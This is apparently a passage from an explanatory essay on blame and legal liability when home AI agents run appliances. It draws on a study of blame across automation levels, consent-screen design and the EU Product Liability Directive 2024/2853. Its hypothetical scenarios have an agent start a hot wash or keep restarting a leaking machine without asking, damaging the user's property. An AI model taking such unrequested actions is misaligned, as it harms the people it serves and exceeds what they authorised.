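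The videos showed four designs. With "command", the user chose every setting by voice. With "instruction", the machine asked about the clothes and gave reasons for its suggestions. With "recommendation", it offered choices without reasons. With "automation", it chose the settings itself.

On average, participants blamed the automated machine most and the command-based one least. But the only significant differences were between command and the other designs (automation, recommendation and instruction), so the study doesn't show that blame rises steadily with each increase in automation.

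Kianzad and colleagues also suggest that giving reasons reduced the blame, because participants blamed the machine that gave reasons slightly less than the one that only offered choices. The difference was far from significant, and with 15 people it could easily be chance. The interviews offer some support. One participant felt that the user should take the blame for a failed wash because the machine had explained the consequences beforehand.

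The washing-machine study and the Tariff Agent studies are fairly consistent with each other. People tend to blame themselves when they made the decision and the machine when it decided for them. If that is right, a company can change who gets the blame by changing who appears to decide.

### Can a consent screen shift the blame unfairly?

Suppose the woman tapped "Agree" in March on a screen that asked whether the agent could run appliances while she was out. The screen did not mention that the agent would start whatever programme was on the dial. The supplier knew it would do this and could have blocked hot washes. She consented, and given the studies of blame she would probably feel partly at fault, but the supplier was much better placed to protect the jumper.

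Suppose the agent had messaged her at 14:05: "Start the wash at 60°C? Wool may shrink." If she had read this and tapped "Yes", it would be fair for her to bear most of the loss. She would have had the relevant information when she needed it, and she could easily have refused.

A consent screen shifts blame unfairly when it makes someone responsible for a decision they lack the knowledge or power to make well. More screens would not necessarily help. If the agent asked forty questions a day, a resident would soon tap "Yes" without reading, and the supplier would have a record of their consent to the agent's mistakes.

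Kianzad and colleagues advise designers to consider giving reasons, partly because this may help manage how far users hold a system accountable. One of the researchers worked for Samsung, which makes washing machines. Reasons are helpful if they let people choose a better wash, but if they mainly make customers blame themselves, they benefit the manufacturer and harm the customer.

One person's agreement is also little evidence that the rest of the household agrees. Under EnergyHub's *Program Terms and Conditions*, the person who applies agrees to be bound by the terms, but the room gets warmer for everyone in the house.

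### What the EU's new law changes

Liability law decides who pays, whether or not a person feels guilty. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will apply to products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. The original text covered only products marketed after that day, and the old rules covered only those marketed before it, so neither covered products marketed on 9 December. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed the gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December".

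The directive makes companies liable without proof of carelessness. An injured person has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Software now clearly counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. According to the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the rules, providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. A voice assistant that controls an appliance can be a component of it if the appliance's manufacturer supplied or authorised the connection, but not if the manufacturer merely made a connection technically possible. The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so someone who runs a hobbyist's agent may have no supplier to claim from.

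Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that arise later from software or updates under their control. Courts must consider a product's ability to learn and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. The recitals mention smart homes and state that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

The company usually has the records, and the new rules on evidence address this problem. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and, where appropriate, to make it easy to understand. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. These rules would have helped the owners of the June ovens, who had to rely on the company's account of what its records showed. The law on access to device data can help people before they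 go to court.

A court also presumes a defect if a product lacks logging that the law requires. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works internally. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. It has no minimum amount for property damage, whereas the 1985 directive excluded the first €500.

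### A flood from the washing machine

Suppose the agent and the washing machine both reached the EU market after the new rules began. The agent starts the machine while the woman is out, and water floods her kitchen. Who has to pay depends on what went wrong.

| Cause of the flood | Who would probably be liable |
|---|---|
| The machine's water valve sticks open | The machine's manufacturer |
| The agent keeps restarting a machine that has stopped because of a leak | The agent's supplier, and the machine's manufacturer too if it built in or authorised the agent and this made the machine defective |
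| The manufacturer's update disables the leak sensor | The manufacturer, even if the machine was safe when sold |
| A plumber fits the hose badly and a defective leak sensor fails to stop the water | The manufacturer, for the full amount, though national law may let it recover some of this from the plumber |
| The woman fits the hose badly and neither product is defective | No company under this directive |

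If both companies are liable, she can claim the whole amount from either one and leave them to divide the cost. If a defect and her own mistake together caused the flood, the court may reduce her compensation.

She could first present photographs of the kitchen and the agent's message that it had started the machine at 14:10. If the court found her claim plausible, it could order the agent's supplier to disclose its record of the commands and sensor readings. The supplier could not use its contract terms to avoid liability, because the directive forbids such exclusions. A warning on a consent screen would not be enough to make a defective agent safe either.

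She could claim for her floor and furniture, and a neighbour downstairs could claim for damaged belongings. The directive does not cover the defective product itself, so she could not use it to claim for the washing machine if the machine's own valve had failed. If her insurer paid for the repairs, it could take over her claim.

The jumper is a harder case. It is property, and its low value does not prevent a claim. But the washing machine ran the programme set on its dial, and a court would have to decide whether an agent that starts a hot wash without asking lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. The agent may just have done its job badly, which is more a matter for contract law.

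Great Britain's older law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, also makes manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness, so the stuck valve would be a similar case there. However, the Act defines a product as goods or electricity, and it is uncertain whether software supplied by itself qualifies. A company also has a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product, which could make the faulty update a harder case. The Act has no equivalent of the EU's new presumptions about evidence, and it does not cover property damage of £275 or less, which would exclude an ordinary jumper but probably not the flood.

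Neither law provides a remedy for everything that people dislike about unrequested actions. Under the EU directive, discomfort or a loss of privacy is not enough for a claim, so a family like the one in Deer Park could claim only if the heat had made somebody ill. The directive also doesn't apply to a partner who merely writes a rule for the household's own machine. If he set up the wash that shrank his partner's jumper, she would have to rely on ordinary national law or, more realistically, ask him to replace it.
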